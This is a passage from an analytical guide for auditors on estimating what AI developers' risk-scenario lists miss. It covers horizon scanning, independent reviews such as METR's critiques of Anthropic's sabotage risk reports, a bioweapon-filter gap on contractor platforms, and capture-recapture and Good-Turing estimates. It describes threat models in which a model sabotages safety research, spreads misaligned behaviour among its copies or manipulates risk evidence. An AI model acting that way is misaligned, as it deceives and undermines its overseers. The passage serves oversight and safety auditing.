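Some issues drop out because they are too familiar. In the 2026 scan, the organisers questioned any issue that more than 55% of the panel had heard of, and they excluded six about funding changes that were already happening. That makes sense for a scan, whose purpose is to find what people have overlooked, but it means an auditor shouldn't treat the final 15 as a ranking of the greatest threats. The auditor should ask for all 96 submissions, because a catastrophe that only one panellist took seriously is more likely to be among the 81 that did not make the final list.

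Scoring can also favour vague entries. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, which reports a scan by the same procedure, warns that a broad issue such as "regulation of bioengineering" typically scores higher than a highly specific one because it covers many smaller issues. Yet Sutherland and Ockendon have found that the most successful issues are often specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. *Trouble on the horizon* argues instead that scans should look for emerging issues and not try to anticipate particular alien species. A specific issue is more useful to an auditor because it is closer to a scenario. With a broad issue, somebody still has to work out who or what causes the harm, and how.

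### What became of the topics

Ten years after their first scan, the organisers traced how each of its 15 topics had developed in the scientific literature and the news media (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019, *Ten years on*). Five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had had moderate effects, one had had a low effect, and three had not emerged.

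So 11 of the 15 topics became at least moderately important. This is a good record for issues that panellists had chosen partly because few people knew about them, though it falls short of the "almost all" that Sutherland and Ockendon claim. The organisers were assessing their own work, and media coverage is an imperfect measure of effects on wildlife. The scan may also have drawn attention to some of the topics.

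More importantly, 73% is the share of listed topics that became important, whereas coverage is the share of important topics that were on the list. If 40 new issues turned out to matter over those ten years and the scan had included 11 of them, its coverage was 28%. If only 15 mattered and it had included the same 11, its coverage was 73%. We can't tell from the published figures which is closer, because the review started from the list and not from a separate record of what happened. Conservationists clearly missed biofuels, but that was before the scans began.

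Shorter look-backs in later scans have the same limitation, and the 2025 one is selective by design, since Sutherland and colleagues describe it as a summary of issues from 2015 that they had correctly identified as increasing in impact. Even their most striking example compares two different measures. They write that electric vehicles far exceeded a projection that 2% of the world's passenger cars might be electric by 2020, because about 5% of cars sold that year were electric. But most cars on the road in 2020 were sold in earlier years, so 5% of sales does not imply that more than 2% of all cars were electric.

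The look-back in the 2026 scan shows how hard it can be to say what counts as a success. One of the 2016 topics was artificial superintelligence, which Sutherland and colleagues say has developed rapidly. The consequences they discuss are mostly more ordinary, such as the risk that conservation money goes to large organisations that can do research remotely. A scan can therefore get credit for a broad topic without having identified the events that followed. Another topic was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents such fishing for at least 16 years, so the harm hasn't happened, and the warning could be counted as either a false alarm or a success.

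A better test would use a record that somebody else keeps. In *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, Puñal-Riobóo and colleagues (2025) aimed to check the accuracy of a Spanish programme that scans for new non-drug health technologies. They collected the programme's files on the technologies it had identified between 2016 and 2023, and reviewed full health technology assessment reports. Evaluators can use both sets of documents to look for misses as well as hits. A technology that needed a full assessment but had never appeared in a scan would count as a miss.

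An AI developer couldn't wait ten years for such a check. It could scan several times a year and keep a separate log of surprises, such as incidents and unexpected abilities in new models. After a year, someone could count how many of these surprises had appeared in the submissions, including submissions the panel had rejected.

### Who takes part, and when to stop

The choice of participants seems likely to affect both methods, but the evidence on scans is mixed. Sutherland and colleagues found little relationship between the panellists' expertise and the topics chosen over ten years. This may be because panellists collect ideas from hundreds of other people, or because the whole panel votes on the final list. The finding doesn't show that the choice of panel is unimportant, because comparing the panels would not reveal a gap in expertise that they all shared. Sutherland and Ockendon say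 they have particularly struggled to find people with a good grasp of the wide range of new technologies.

AI models could widen the search, although the little evidence from the scans is not encouraging. While preparing the workshop for the 2026 scan, the organisers found that participants had used generative AI to prepare two submissions. They gave both extra scrutiny, and neither reached the top 15. Two submissions are far too few to judge the idea, and a candidate that ranks low for novelty and impact may still be useful to an auditor.

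Pre-mortems and horizon scanning can add scenarios to a set, but neither shows how many are still missing. EFCOG advises facilitators to end the silent writing when fewer than 20% of the team are writing at the same time. This is a sensible rule for running a meeting, but people can run out of ideas before they have covered all the risks. The conservation scans end with 15 topics every year, regardless of how many threats there are. If a session produces nothing new, the set might be nearly complete, or the team might have the same blind spots as the people who wrote it.

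A pre-mortem can also lose track of how many people thought of each risk. When participants read out their written reasons in turn, each gives one that nobody has mentioned yet, so the final list doesn't show the overlap. This overlap matters because if most risks appear on only one person's sheet, another participant would probably have added more. An auditor should therefore collect the individual sheets before the discussion starts.

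## Commissioning an independent team

Colleagues tend to overlook the same things, so another pre-mortem with the same staff may add little. An auditor can instead commission an independent red team, a group the authors don't control, to find scenarios missing from the set.

A team that challenges a scenario list asks who else could cause harm, what access they would have, and which chain of events would follow. This differs from the work of a "red team", which in AI usually means people who attack a system, for example by trying to trick a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent. They start from a harm that the company has already listed and look for ways around its safeguards.

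A failure at Anthropic shows why the difference matters. The company uses filters to block help with biological weapons, but for eleven months they did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Roughly 50,000 people had access. Testers could have attacked the filters on the public product that whole time without finding the gap, because the filters themselves weren't at fault. Finding it required asking who could use the models without the filters. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, did not consider these platforms.

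### What makes a team independent

Independence has several parts, and an auditor can check each one separately.

| Question | How a bad answer hurts coverage | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays and appoints the team? | Members who want more work may avoid unwelcome scenarios | The contract, and the team's other income from AI developers |
| Has the team seen the original list? | Its ideas stay close to the existing entries | A dated copy of its own list, filed before it received the original |
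| Does it share training, data or methods with the authors? | It misses what they missed | Members' careers, sources and methods |
| What access does it have? | It can't find scenarios that depend on internal arrangements | A record of the documents, systems and staff it could consult |
| Who can suppress its report? | Readers never learn about the omission | The publication terms |

A team can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. In 2025, Anthropic's own stress-testing team criticised a draft of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The team had excellent access but worked for the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also reviewed the draft. It had to ask Anthropic for information, but it had no financial relationship with the company, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an account from Anthropic's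 side. Many developers' policies don't provide even for internal scrutiny. Stelling and colleagues rated twelve frameworks and gave seven of them 0% for involving internal auditors.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July bars reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic, or family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, must approve the choice. The policy also excludes teams that rely "entirely" on continued work with Anthropic and its peers for their income and standing. This standard is lenient, since a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers could still pass.

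The policy does not address shared training. It requires reviewers to have significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, which helps them judge the evidence, but people with that experience have probably read the same papers as the authors. In the hospital trials described earlier, the two teams of pharmacists from one department agreed far more than the two teams from different hospitals, which suggests that shared training matters. An auditor should therefore include people from other fields. Someone who had managed a staffing agency or investigated fraud might have thought of the contractor platforms sooner than another AI researcher.

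A developer may be able to suppress a review of its own work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto, though METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the company had trained the model. METR was also free to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it had never appeared. Any auditor could request this simple safeguard. METR wants to limit the developer's control to redactions, and Anthropic promises in its July policy that reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential.

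### A blind list or a critique

The team can produce a blind list or a critique. For a blind list, it receives a description of the system and the agreed scope, and writes its own scenarios without seeing the developer's. For a critique, it reads the developer's list and reports what is missing or wrong.

Suppose a developer has 40 scenarios, and a team that hasn't seen them writes 30, of which 18 match the developer's. The auditor has 12 possible omissions to investigate, and knows the developer had already thought of 60% of what the team found. The 18 matches also show that the team can find scenarios the developer takes seriously. If the team instead read the 40 scenarios first and suggested eight more, the auditor couldn't tell how many of the 40 the team would have found by itself. If it suggested none, the list might be complete, or the team might not have looked very hard.

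Critiquing an existing list takes less time than having a team write its own without seeing it, because nobody has to rediscover known scenarios. Critics can also find faults that a team that hasn't seen the list can't, such as a weak reason for excluding a scenario or an assumption that has disappeared since the previous version. However, people who have just read a list are likely to think of variations on it and accept its categories.

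If the budget allows, the team should both write its own list of scenarios blind and criticise the developer's list. The blind list should come first, because team members can't forget the developer's scenarios once they have read them. They would file their own list with the auditor before opening the developer's.

A developer's risk documents tend to follow its list of threats, so to keep the team blind to that list, somebody has to write a neutral description of who uses the models, through which channels, and with which tools and permissions. The team should be free to question this description, so that it doesn't inherit a gap as the warfarin teams did from their shared diagram. Specialists in AI safety may already have read the developer's published list, which is another reason to recruit from outside the field.

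### What outside reviewers said about the lists

In three reviews, METR judged whether Anthropic had covered enough ways for a catastrophe to happen. In each case, Anthropic argued that the overall risk was low because it had dealt with a short list of possibilities.

| METR's review | What Anthropic covered | Did METR agree that this was enough? | What METR added |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Claude Opus 4 | Nine pathways to sabotage | Yes | A model could steer safety research in the wrong direction |
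| March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Eight pathways to sabotage | Yes | The conclusion depends on how other AI developers use Claude |
| May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Full automation of research and development | Uncertain | AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it |

The first row comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had considered how a model might spoil safety experiments or code. METR pointed out that a model could also do damage by influencing which questions a team works on. This is a new scenario within an existing category.

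METR reached its verdict by reading unredacted drafts, sending Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, asking follow-up questions and interviewing one employee. It did not describe a separate search for a tenth pathway. Its agreement shows that informed outsiders found the list reasonable, which is weaker evidence of completeness than a search that found no missing pathways.

By 2026, Anthropic had dropped one of the nine pathways, leaks that sabotage the AI developer. METR agreed that the remaining eight were enough and did not discuss the change. It did notice that Anthropic had also deleted an assumption from the 2025 report, that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale in a way that might give Claude greater opportunities for sabotage. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, because the case against sabotage at other developers would be much weaker if the assumption were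 false. An auditor can make the same kind of comparison with little effort by lining up two versions of a list and asking why each item was deleted.

The final version of a review can understate what the reviewers contributed, since authors often fix problems before publication. METR helpfully listed the objections it withdrew after Anthropic revised its 2026 draft, and at least two of them concerned coverage:

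- The draft treated reinforcement learning, a stage of training based on rewards, as the main source of dangerous goals. METR objected that other stages of training could also produce them.
- The draft did not consider whether misaligned behaviour could spread among copies of the model outside Anthropic and then reach the copies inside.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that drafting the report and working with internal and external reviewers led them to "substantially revise our threat models". They don't say which changes came from whom. If developers logged each new scenario and who suggested it, an auditor could see how much the external reviewers had added.

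METR made its clearest addition in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and development, and that this was enough to consider the risk low. METR replied that progress in AI could speed up enormously without full automation, if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the overall direction. METR also questioned Anthropic's use of AI research as an early warning for other fields. It thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would become dangerous first, but wanted an explicit argument that biology or cybersecurity wouldn't do so sooner.

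METR still agreed that the risk from this model was very low. It relied on outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any relevant science after months of public use. So the missing scenario weakened Anthropic's argument but did not overturn its conclusion. The same omission might matter much more for a later model. Under Anthropic's July policy, either full automation or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress crosses the threshold.

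These reviews show that outsiders can add credible scenarios, but not what share of the missing scenarios METR found, because METR did not write a blind list and nobody knows how many were missing.

### What the reviewers weren't asked

METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, saying it lacked expertise in those fields. The contractor platforms belonged in those sections. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low" after discovering the gap, although the company thinks it is very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

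A specialist in biological weapons could easily have missed the gap too. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging of flagged traffic, so a reviewer who asked for the logs would have seen nothing wrong. A better request would have been for a list of every way anyone can use a model, with the safeguards that apply to each. An outsider can ask for this without knowing much about biology, but needs enough access to check the answer.

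Under its policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers to address four topics: whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree, and how to reduce the risks. None of these is directly about whether the list of threats is complete. METR raised omissions as faults in the reasoning, but another reviewer could cover all four topics without looking for omissions. The policy also lets Anthropic divide a report among specialists. If it does, somebody needs to be responsible for scenarios that fall between their sections.

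Other reviews have had an even narrower scope. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations to OpenAI about a method for estimating the most harm people could do with its openly released models, but did not try to assess the model's capabilities as a whole. Such a review is legitimate, but readers shouldn't take it as approval of OpenAI's whole list of risks. An auditor who wants to know about omissions should put that question in the contract.

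Readers can spot some omissions without special access. Anthropic explicitly claimed in its August 2026 report that its threat modelling was sufficient, which gave readers something specific to dispute. Working from the published document, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the misalignment section concentrated on intentional harm and neglected the damage an AI system might do incidentally while pursuing something else. Mowshowitz also found it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the main threat models. Even if both were deliberate decisions about scope, a reader can still ask whether the scope is too narrow to support a conclusion about catastrophic risk.

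Mowshowitz also made a more general objection. If a company lists eight pathways and designs precautions against each, its success on those eight is weak evidence that its precautions would work against a ninth that it hasn't thought of. The eight would be a fair test only if the company had not prepared for them specifically.

This seems right about precautions designed for one pathway, but less convincing about precautions that work against many. In 2025, Anthropic argued that its model was unreliable at long and complex tasks. That unreliability would also hinder an unlisted form of sabotage that required such a task, though not a simple one. An auditor could therefore ask which precautions would work against unlisted pathways, and direct the outside team to the kinds of pathway that none of those precautions would stop.

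METR has also done its own assessment instead of commenting on a developer's. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement, which Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces. This arrangement is better for finding omissions because METR could organise the analysis itself. But the report covered only agents that intentionally cause harm within an AI company, so contractors who misuse a model were still outside its scope.

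### Language models as a second team

A language model can write a second list of scenarios quickly and cheaply. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI assistance in safety engineering, cites studies that tried language models on HAZOP, STPA and product risk assessment.

Comparisons between models and experts are easy to misread. Suppose experts list 50 hazards and a model lists 80, of which 35 match. The model has found 70% of the experts' hazards, but this figure doesn't count the 45 entries that the experts didn't have. If specialists judge 10 of those to be credible, the model has found 10 omissions in the experts' list. The drawback is that somebody had to read and reject the other 35 unmatched entries.

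Anthropic gave one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the August report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, the model made three criticisms, including that one section was too reassuring and that Anthropic should have published some account of an incident it had redacted. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them, but said it would have needed more time to address the first two in more detail. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the report but did not.

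Few outside teams would get this much access. But the question was about what Anthropic already knew, so the exercise was better suited to finding withheld information than to finding scenarios nobody at the company had considered. The model also noted a conflict of interest, since it is a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It may share any flaw that affects their judgement, and even without such a flaw it is likely to share their gaps in knowledge. Anthropic anticipates part of this problem in its policy, which warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and that developers would then have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence.

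Running the same model several times helps only with some omissions. Suppose a scenario has a 10% chance of appearing in any one run.

| Procedure | Chance that the scenario reaches the final list |
|---|---|
| One run | 10% |
| Five runs, keeping what most of them contain | 0.9% |
| Five runs, keeping everything | 41% |
| Twenty runs, keeping everything | 88% |

Majority voting is a reasonable way to remove mistakes, but it also removes unusual scenarios. An auditor should keep every entry and have people reject the implausible ones. If nothing in the model's training or instructions leads to a scenario, running the model more times won't produce it.

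Using several models should help more, provided that they make different mistakes. If two models each miss 30% of the relevant scenarios independently, together they will miss 9%. If they miss the same ones, the second model adds nothing. The combined figure is probably between 9% and 30%, since developers train their models on much of the same public text. METR recommends using several language models for important reviews, and ideally having people check the results, partly because a single system may miss an important issue.

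The tool built around a model can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools, treating the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls, instructions that change between runs, reports that go out with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. An auditor can guard against these by saving every input and output, fixing the model version and instructions, and checking the description against its source. These controls make the search easier to reproduce and check, but the model can still miss a scenario even with all of them in place.

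People should write their own lists before they see the model's. *The Competence Shadow* draws on research into automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. A team that sees a long, fluent list first could easily conclude that little remains to be found. Once the team has its own lists, the model can critique them by looking for scenarios to add.

A language model may not be blind even if nobody shows it the developer's list, because that list may have been in its training data. If a model writes 30 scenarios and 27 of them match the developer's, the 90% overlap may be due to the model having learned from the developer's published framework, or from the same papers the developer read, rather than to good coverage. An auditor can still investigate the other three scenarios as possible omissions, but shouldn't use the overlap to estimate how many more are missing.

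## Estimating how many scenarios are missing

If two teams list scenarios without seeing each other's work, an auditor can use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many scenarios both teams missed. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back. If half the fish in a later catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

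### From the overlap to a total

Take the example from the previous section, in which a developer has 40 scenarios and an outside team writes 30 of its own, of which 18 match. The team found 18 of the developer's 40, or 45%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 30 scenarios are 45% of everything there is to find, and the total is 30 ÷ 0.45, or about 67. In general:

total = (first list × second list) / overlap.

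The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 18 = 52 different scenarios, so about 15 are on neither list.

With lists this short, the estimate is very imprecise. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) works out the uncertainty for a similar problem, in which two authors search separately for papers to include in a literature survey. Its formulas give a total of about 69 here, with a standard deviation of about 8. The number missing from both lists could plausibly be anything from almost none to just over 30. If the two lists have nothing in common, the simple formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

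### Two contractors with one requirement

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, tried the formula on a British defence project. The Ministry of Defence was paying two competing companies to design the same piece of equipment for a land vehicle, and each company kept its own hazard log. An independent safety auditor compared the logs halfway through the design work, and a different auditor, who had not seen the earlier results, compared them at the end.

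| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | On both lists | Different hazards found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, with optional extras | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 83.6 |
| Halfway, without the extras | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End of the phase | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

The number of missing hazards fell from about 20 at the halfway point to about one, partly because the project abandoned some extra features. Leaving out the hazards from those features reduces the halfway figure to between 11 and 12, so that part of the drop didn't come from finding new hazards.

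Caseley and colleagues suggest that the rest of the improvement may reflect a maturing search. Contractor 2 did add eight hazards to its list, and the overlap rose from 22 to 35. But better searching can't be the whole explanation, because the number of different hazards fell from 56 to 46. The final estimate of the total, 46.9, is lower than the 56 hazards the contractors had already found halfway through.

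At least nine hazards therefore need explaining. The contractors may have merged duplicates, changed their designs, or dropped hazards that turned out not to apply. The second auditor may also have matched entries more generously, which would have increased the overlap and reduced the number of distinct hazards.

The lists may also have converged because both contractors worked to the same safety standard and used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. Using similar checklists would make the lists more alike without adding anything the checklists omit.

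The published figures don't show how much each explanation contributed. To find out, someone would have to ask why each hazard disappeared from a list, and have the same person match both pairs of logs.

The unmatched entries were probably more useful than the estimate. For example, only one contractor had listed excessive vibration, and only the other had listed inadequate ventilation. The Ministry told the winning company about some hazards it might have missed.

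### When the overlap misleads

The formula works only if the searches are independent. Webster and Kemp call searches independent when one searcher's finding an item doesn't affect the other's chance of finding it. Keeping the teams apart prevents copying, but their results will still be correlated if the same scenarios are easier for both teams to find.

Caseley and colleagues give an example in which one team finds 30 hazards and the other finds 20, all of them among the 30. The formula gives a total of 30, so nothing seems to be missing. The first team may have found everything, or the second team may have searched quickly and found only the obvious hazards, which the first team was bound to find too.

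The error can be large. Suppose 100 scenarios exist and each team finds 45 of them. The table shows the average results for three pairs of teams.

| What the teams are good at | On both lists | Different scenarios found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each team has a 45% chance of finding any scenario | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| Both find 80% of the same half and 10% of the other half | 33 | 58 | 62 |
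| Each finds 80% of the half in which the other finds 10% | 8 | 82 | 253 |

When both teams are good at finding the same half of the scenarios, an auditor would conclude that about five are missing, although the true number is more than 40. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low because scenarios that neither team could have found add nothing to either list or to the overlap, so the estimate is the same however many there are.

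Teams with opposite strengths produce the worst estimate, but they also find the most scenarios. Recruiting people from other fields is therefore a good way to find omissions, but it can make the estimate much too high. If an auditor has to choose, the longer list is worth more than the better estimate.

AI specialists share so many sources that an estimate seems more likely to be too low than too high. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep searching, but a low one is only weak reassurance. A third team would help somewhat, because the auditor could compare the totals from the three possible pairs of lists. Very different totals would show that something was wrong with the assumptions, though similar totals would not rule out a shared blind spot.

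### What counts as a match

The formula divides by the overlap, so the result depends heavily on which entries the auditor treats as the same. The two warfarin workshops had few risks in common, and the formula gives a total of about 258 risks if only full matches count, but about 157 if partial matches count too.

Some matches in the defence project were easy, such as "exposure to excessive noise" with "high audible noise level", but others were harder. One contractor had a single entry for human error, while the other had separate entries for a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals. An auditor could reasonably count these as one match, three or none.

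Even entries that clearly match may differ in severity. The contractors gave the same severity to only 23 of the 35 hazards that appeared on both final lists. They differed by three grades on two hazards, with one contractor rating the hazard negligible and the other catastrophic. The differences often had a good reason, such as one design using more toxic materials, but two entries that differ this much may not describe the same scenario.

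AI scenarios are probably harder to match across lists than noise levels are. Suppose one list has "a terrorist group uses a model to design a pathogen" and another has "a model helps an amateur to fix a failed laboratory experiment". Both are biological misuse, but they differ in who is involved, what help those people need and which precautions work best. If scenarios are matched by categories as broad as "misuse" and "accidents", any two lists will agree completely, and the formula will give an estimate of zero missing scenarios.

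*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (Berenberg and Bagrow, 2018) compared two ways of matching on a much larger scale. It used two public databases of what people believe causes what, such as "virus causes sickness". The databases contained 12,741 and 5,316 causes and effects. 208 entries appeared in both with exactly the same wording, which gave an estimated total of about 326,000. When software also merged entries with nearly the same meaning, the estimate fell to about 294,000.

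That 10% difference is within the margin of error, which was about 43,000 either way for the first estimate. But the software combined only about 5% of the entries, because Berenberg and Bagrow made its matching rule just strict enough to keep it from merging causes with their own effects. A looser rule could have changed the total much more. They also question whether the two databases are independent.

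*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method entirely for security flaws found by automated testing, because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause and because the test results aren't independent. For scenario lists, a complete rejection seems too strong, provided that the auditor is open about the uncertainty. Before seeing the lists, the auditor could write down a strict rule and a loose rule for when two scenarios count as the same, then have two people apply them separately and publish both estimates. If the strict rule gives an estimate of 80 missing scenarios and the loose rule gives five, the lists can't settle how many are missing.

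### Scenarios that come up only once

When many people contribute, an auditor can also look at how often each scenario comes up. The Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to codebreaking in the Second World War, gives the missing mass, the probability that the next item will be of a kind not seen before:

missing mass = items seen once / all draws.

Suppose an auditor collects 200 submissions and, after merging duplicates, has 60 distinct scenarios. Thirty came up once, 12 came up twice, and the other 18 came up more often. The missing mass is the 30 scenarios that came up once divided by the 200 submissions, or 15%, so the next submission has roughly a 15% chance of containing a new scenario.

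*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2026) explains the formula by leaving out one observation at a time. A submission would have been new to someone who had read the other 199 only if its scenario came up once. This is true of 30 of the 200 submissions.

The formula is fairly accurate even for a modest sample, if the draws are independent and come from the same source. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) calculates the worst-case typical error, which is about 5.5 percentage points for 200 submissions. With the counts in this example, the typical error is nearer 3.5 points. The true figure could easily be 12% or 18%, but it is unlikely to be 1% or 40%.

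The missing mass doesn't show *how many* scenarios are missing. For that, the statistician Anne Chao proposed a formula that also uses the number of scenarios seen twice:

total ≥ distinct scenarios seen + (seen once)² / (2 × seen twice).

In the example, this is 60 + 30² / (2 × 12) = 97.5, so at least 37 or 38 scenarios are still missing.

The formula follows if the less obvious scenarios are all equally likely to come up, each λ times on average in 200 submissions. The numbers of scenarios seen zero times, once and twice should then be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Dividing the number seen twice by the number seen once gives λ/2. Here that is 12/30, or 0.4, so λ is 0.8. The number never seen is the number seen once divided by λ, which is 30 / 0.8 = 37.5.

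Some scenarios are much less likely to come up than others, and more of those will be missing than the formula estimates. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues explain in *Reachable Coverage* that this is why Chao offered only a lower bound. For example, a missing mass of 15% could consist of 15 scenarios that each have a 1% chance of coming up in the next submission, or of 15,000 that each have a 0.001% chance. *Getting It All from the Crowd* (2012), which considers lists that large groups of people compile, also treats Chao's figure as a lower bound.

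Based on the same 200 submissions, the listed scenarios account for about 85% of what people would suggest but at most 62% of all the scenarios there are (60 / 97.5). An auditor who reports "coverage" without saying which measure they mean could badly mislead readers.

*Knowing when to stop* (2025) applies Chao's formula to catalogues of Gregorian chant. It prefers the lower bound because this reduces the risk of exaggerating the gains from more cataloguing. This caution makes sense when the worst outcome is a wasted trip to an archive. In a safety assessment, stopping too early is usually much worse than searching too long, so a cautious auditor would want an upper bound, which Chao's formula can't provide.

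### How the estimates perform in software testing

Software testers have tried these formulas more thoroughly than risk analysts have. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies them to fuzzing, in which a tool called a fuzzer feeds a program many automatically generated inputs to see what breaks. Each new route that an input takes through the program's code counts as a new species. In one example, Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-handling library for a week. Putting the published counts into Chao's formula gives the following totals.

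| Running time | Routes found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | About 6,370 |
| 24 hours | About 5,100 | About 5,200 |
| 7 days | 5,392 | 5,408 |

After 12 hours, 447 routes had come up only once, which suggested that many were still undiscovered. After 24 hours, only 95 had come up just once, and the missing mass was less than one in a million. Böhme suggests that a tester could reasonably have stopped then, because the fuzzer had apparently found 98% of the routes it could reach. But by the end of the week it had found about 190 more routes than the total estimated at 24 hours. An estimate of 98% can be good enough for deciding how to use a tester's time, but it doesn't justify claiming that almost nothing is left.

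In a larger test, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues compared seven estimators. All seven predicted "false peaks", maximums that the fuzzers reached and then exceeded. The team also examined week-long runs on 32 programs and found no sign of a ceiling for 31 of them.

The error in such estimates is hard to measure because nobody knows the true total for a large program. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tests. One is to generate artificial programs for which the total is known. The other is to group the same data differently, for example into 60-minute blocks instead of 15-minute ones, and check that the estimate stays about the same. An auditor could use the second test by grouping the submissions once by person and once by workshop. If the two estimates were far apart, neither would deserve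 much trust.

Grouping matters because discoveries often come in clusters. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which one input reaches a rarely used section of code and finds about a thousand new elements at once. The Good-Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to more than 10, which is impossible for a probability. They solve this by counting the inputs that found at least one element seen only once, instead of counting the elements. In their tests on real software, the corrected method had about a fifth of the original method's error.

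People's ideas come in clusters too. Suppose the 200 submissions came from 40 people who each wrote five, and the 30 scenarios that came up only once were all written by 12 of those people. The original formula gives 30 / 40, so the next person should add 0.75 new scenarios on average. The corrected one gives 12 / 40, a 30% chance that the next person will add anything new. Both numbers would help an auditor decide whether to interview a 41st person.

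Neither figure is much help in predicting what another 40 people would add. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that predictions for the next draw are stable, but that predictions for a new sample as large as the first can change greatly after small changes in the counts. After ten minutes, Böhme's fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the code, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. It actually reached 83.3%, because it builds on its own discoveries and had suddenly made rapid progress. A team of analysts could also make sudden progress after one person suggests a new line of thought.

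### How much driving is enough?

Developers of self-driving cars face a similar question when they record traffic and sort it into types of scenario. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) uses drone recordings of German motorways. Software divided three-second scenes into categories, such as a car changing lanes in a particular kind of traffic. The researchers then added an imaginary, unrecorded category and calculated how many scenes they would need for a 95% chance of seeing every category, including that one.

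| Known categories | Imaginary category is 1 in 1,000 scenes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

For a single category that makes up a share *p* of all scenes, the answer is about 3/*p*, the same shortcut as for accidents that haven't happened in 1,000 plant-years. That explains the figures of about 300,000 in the right-hand column, where the imaginary category is by far the hardest to find. In the column for 1 in 1,000, the figures depend heavily on the number of known categories, because dividing scenes more finely creates some known categories that are rarer than the imaginary one.

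The researchers' main dataset had 9,841 scenes. By this test, the dataset would be complete if its scenes are sorted into 64 categories but would need to be three times as large with 128, even though the traffic is the same. Roßberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to choose the right number of categories. This is the matching problem again, since broader categories amount to looser matches.

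The calculation also needs scenes that represent normal traffic, but the researchers had balanced their data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common, unlike on a real motorway. Even the strictest threshold is modest for a safety test. With one scene every three seconds, a category that makes up 1 in 100,000 scenes occurs about once in 83 hours of driving, and the situations that lead to fatal crashes can be much rarer.

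Other coverage measures address easier problems than estimating how many scenarios are missing. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) draws more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from the same set of recordings. It shows that 100% coverage is possible under certain conditions, but leaves the measurement of completeness to future research. Its coverage percentage measures how well the data cover the aspects that experts chose in advance. Roßberg and colleagues object that such a method can't detect a scenario outside those aspects.

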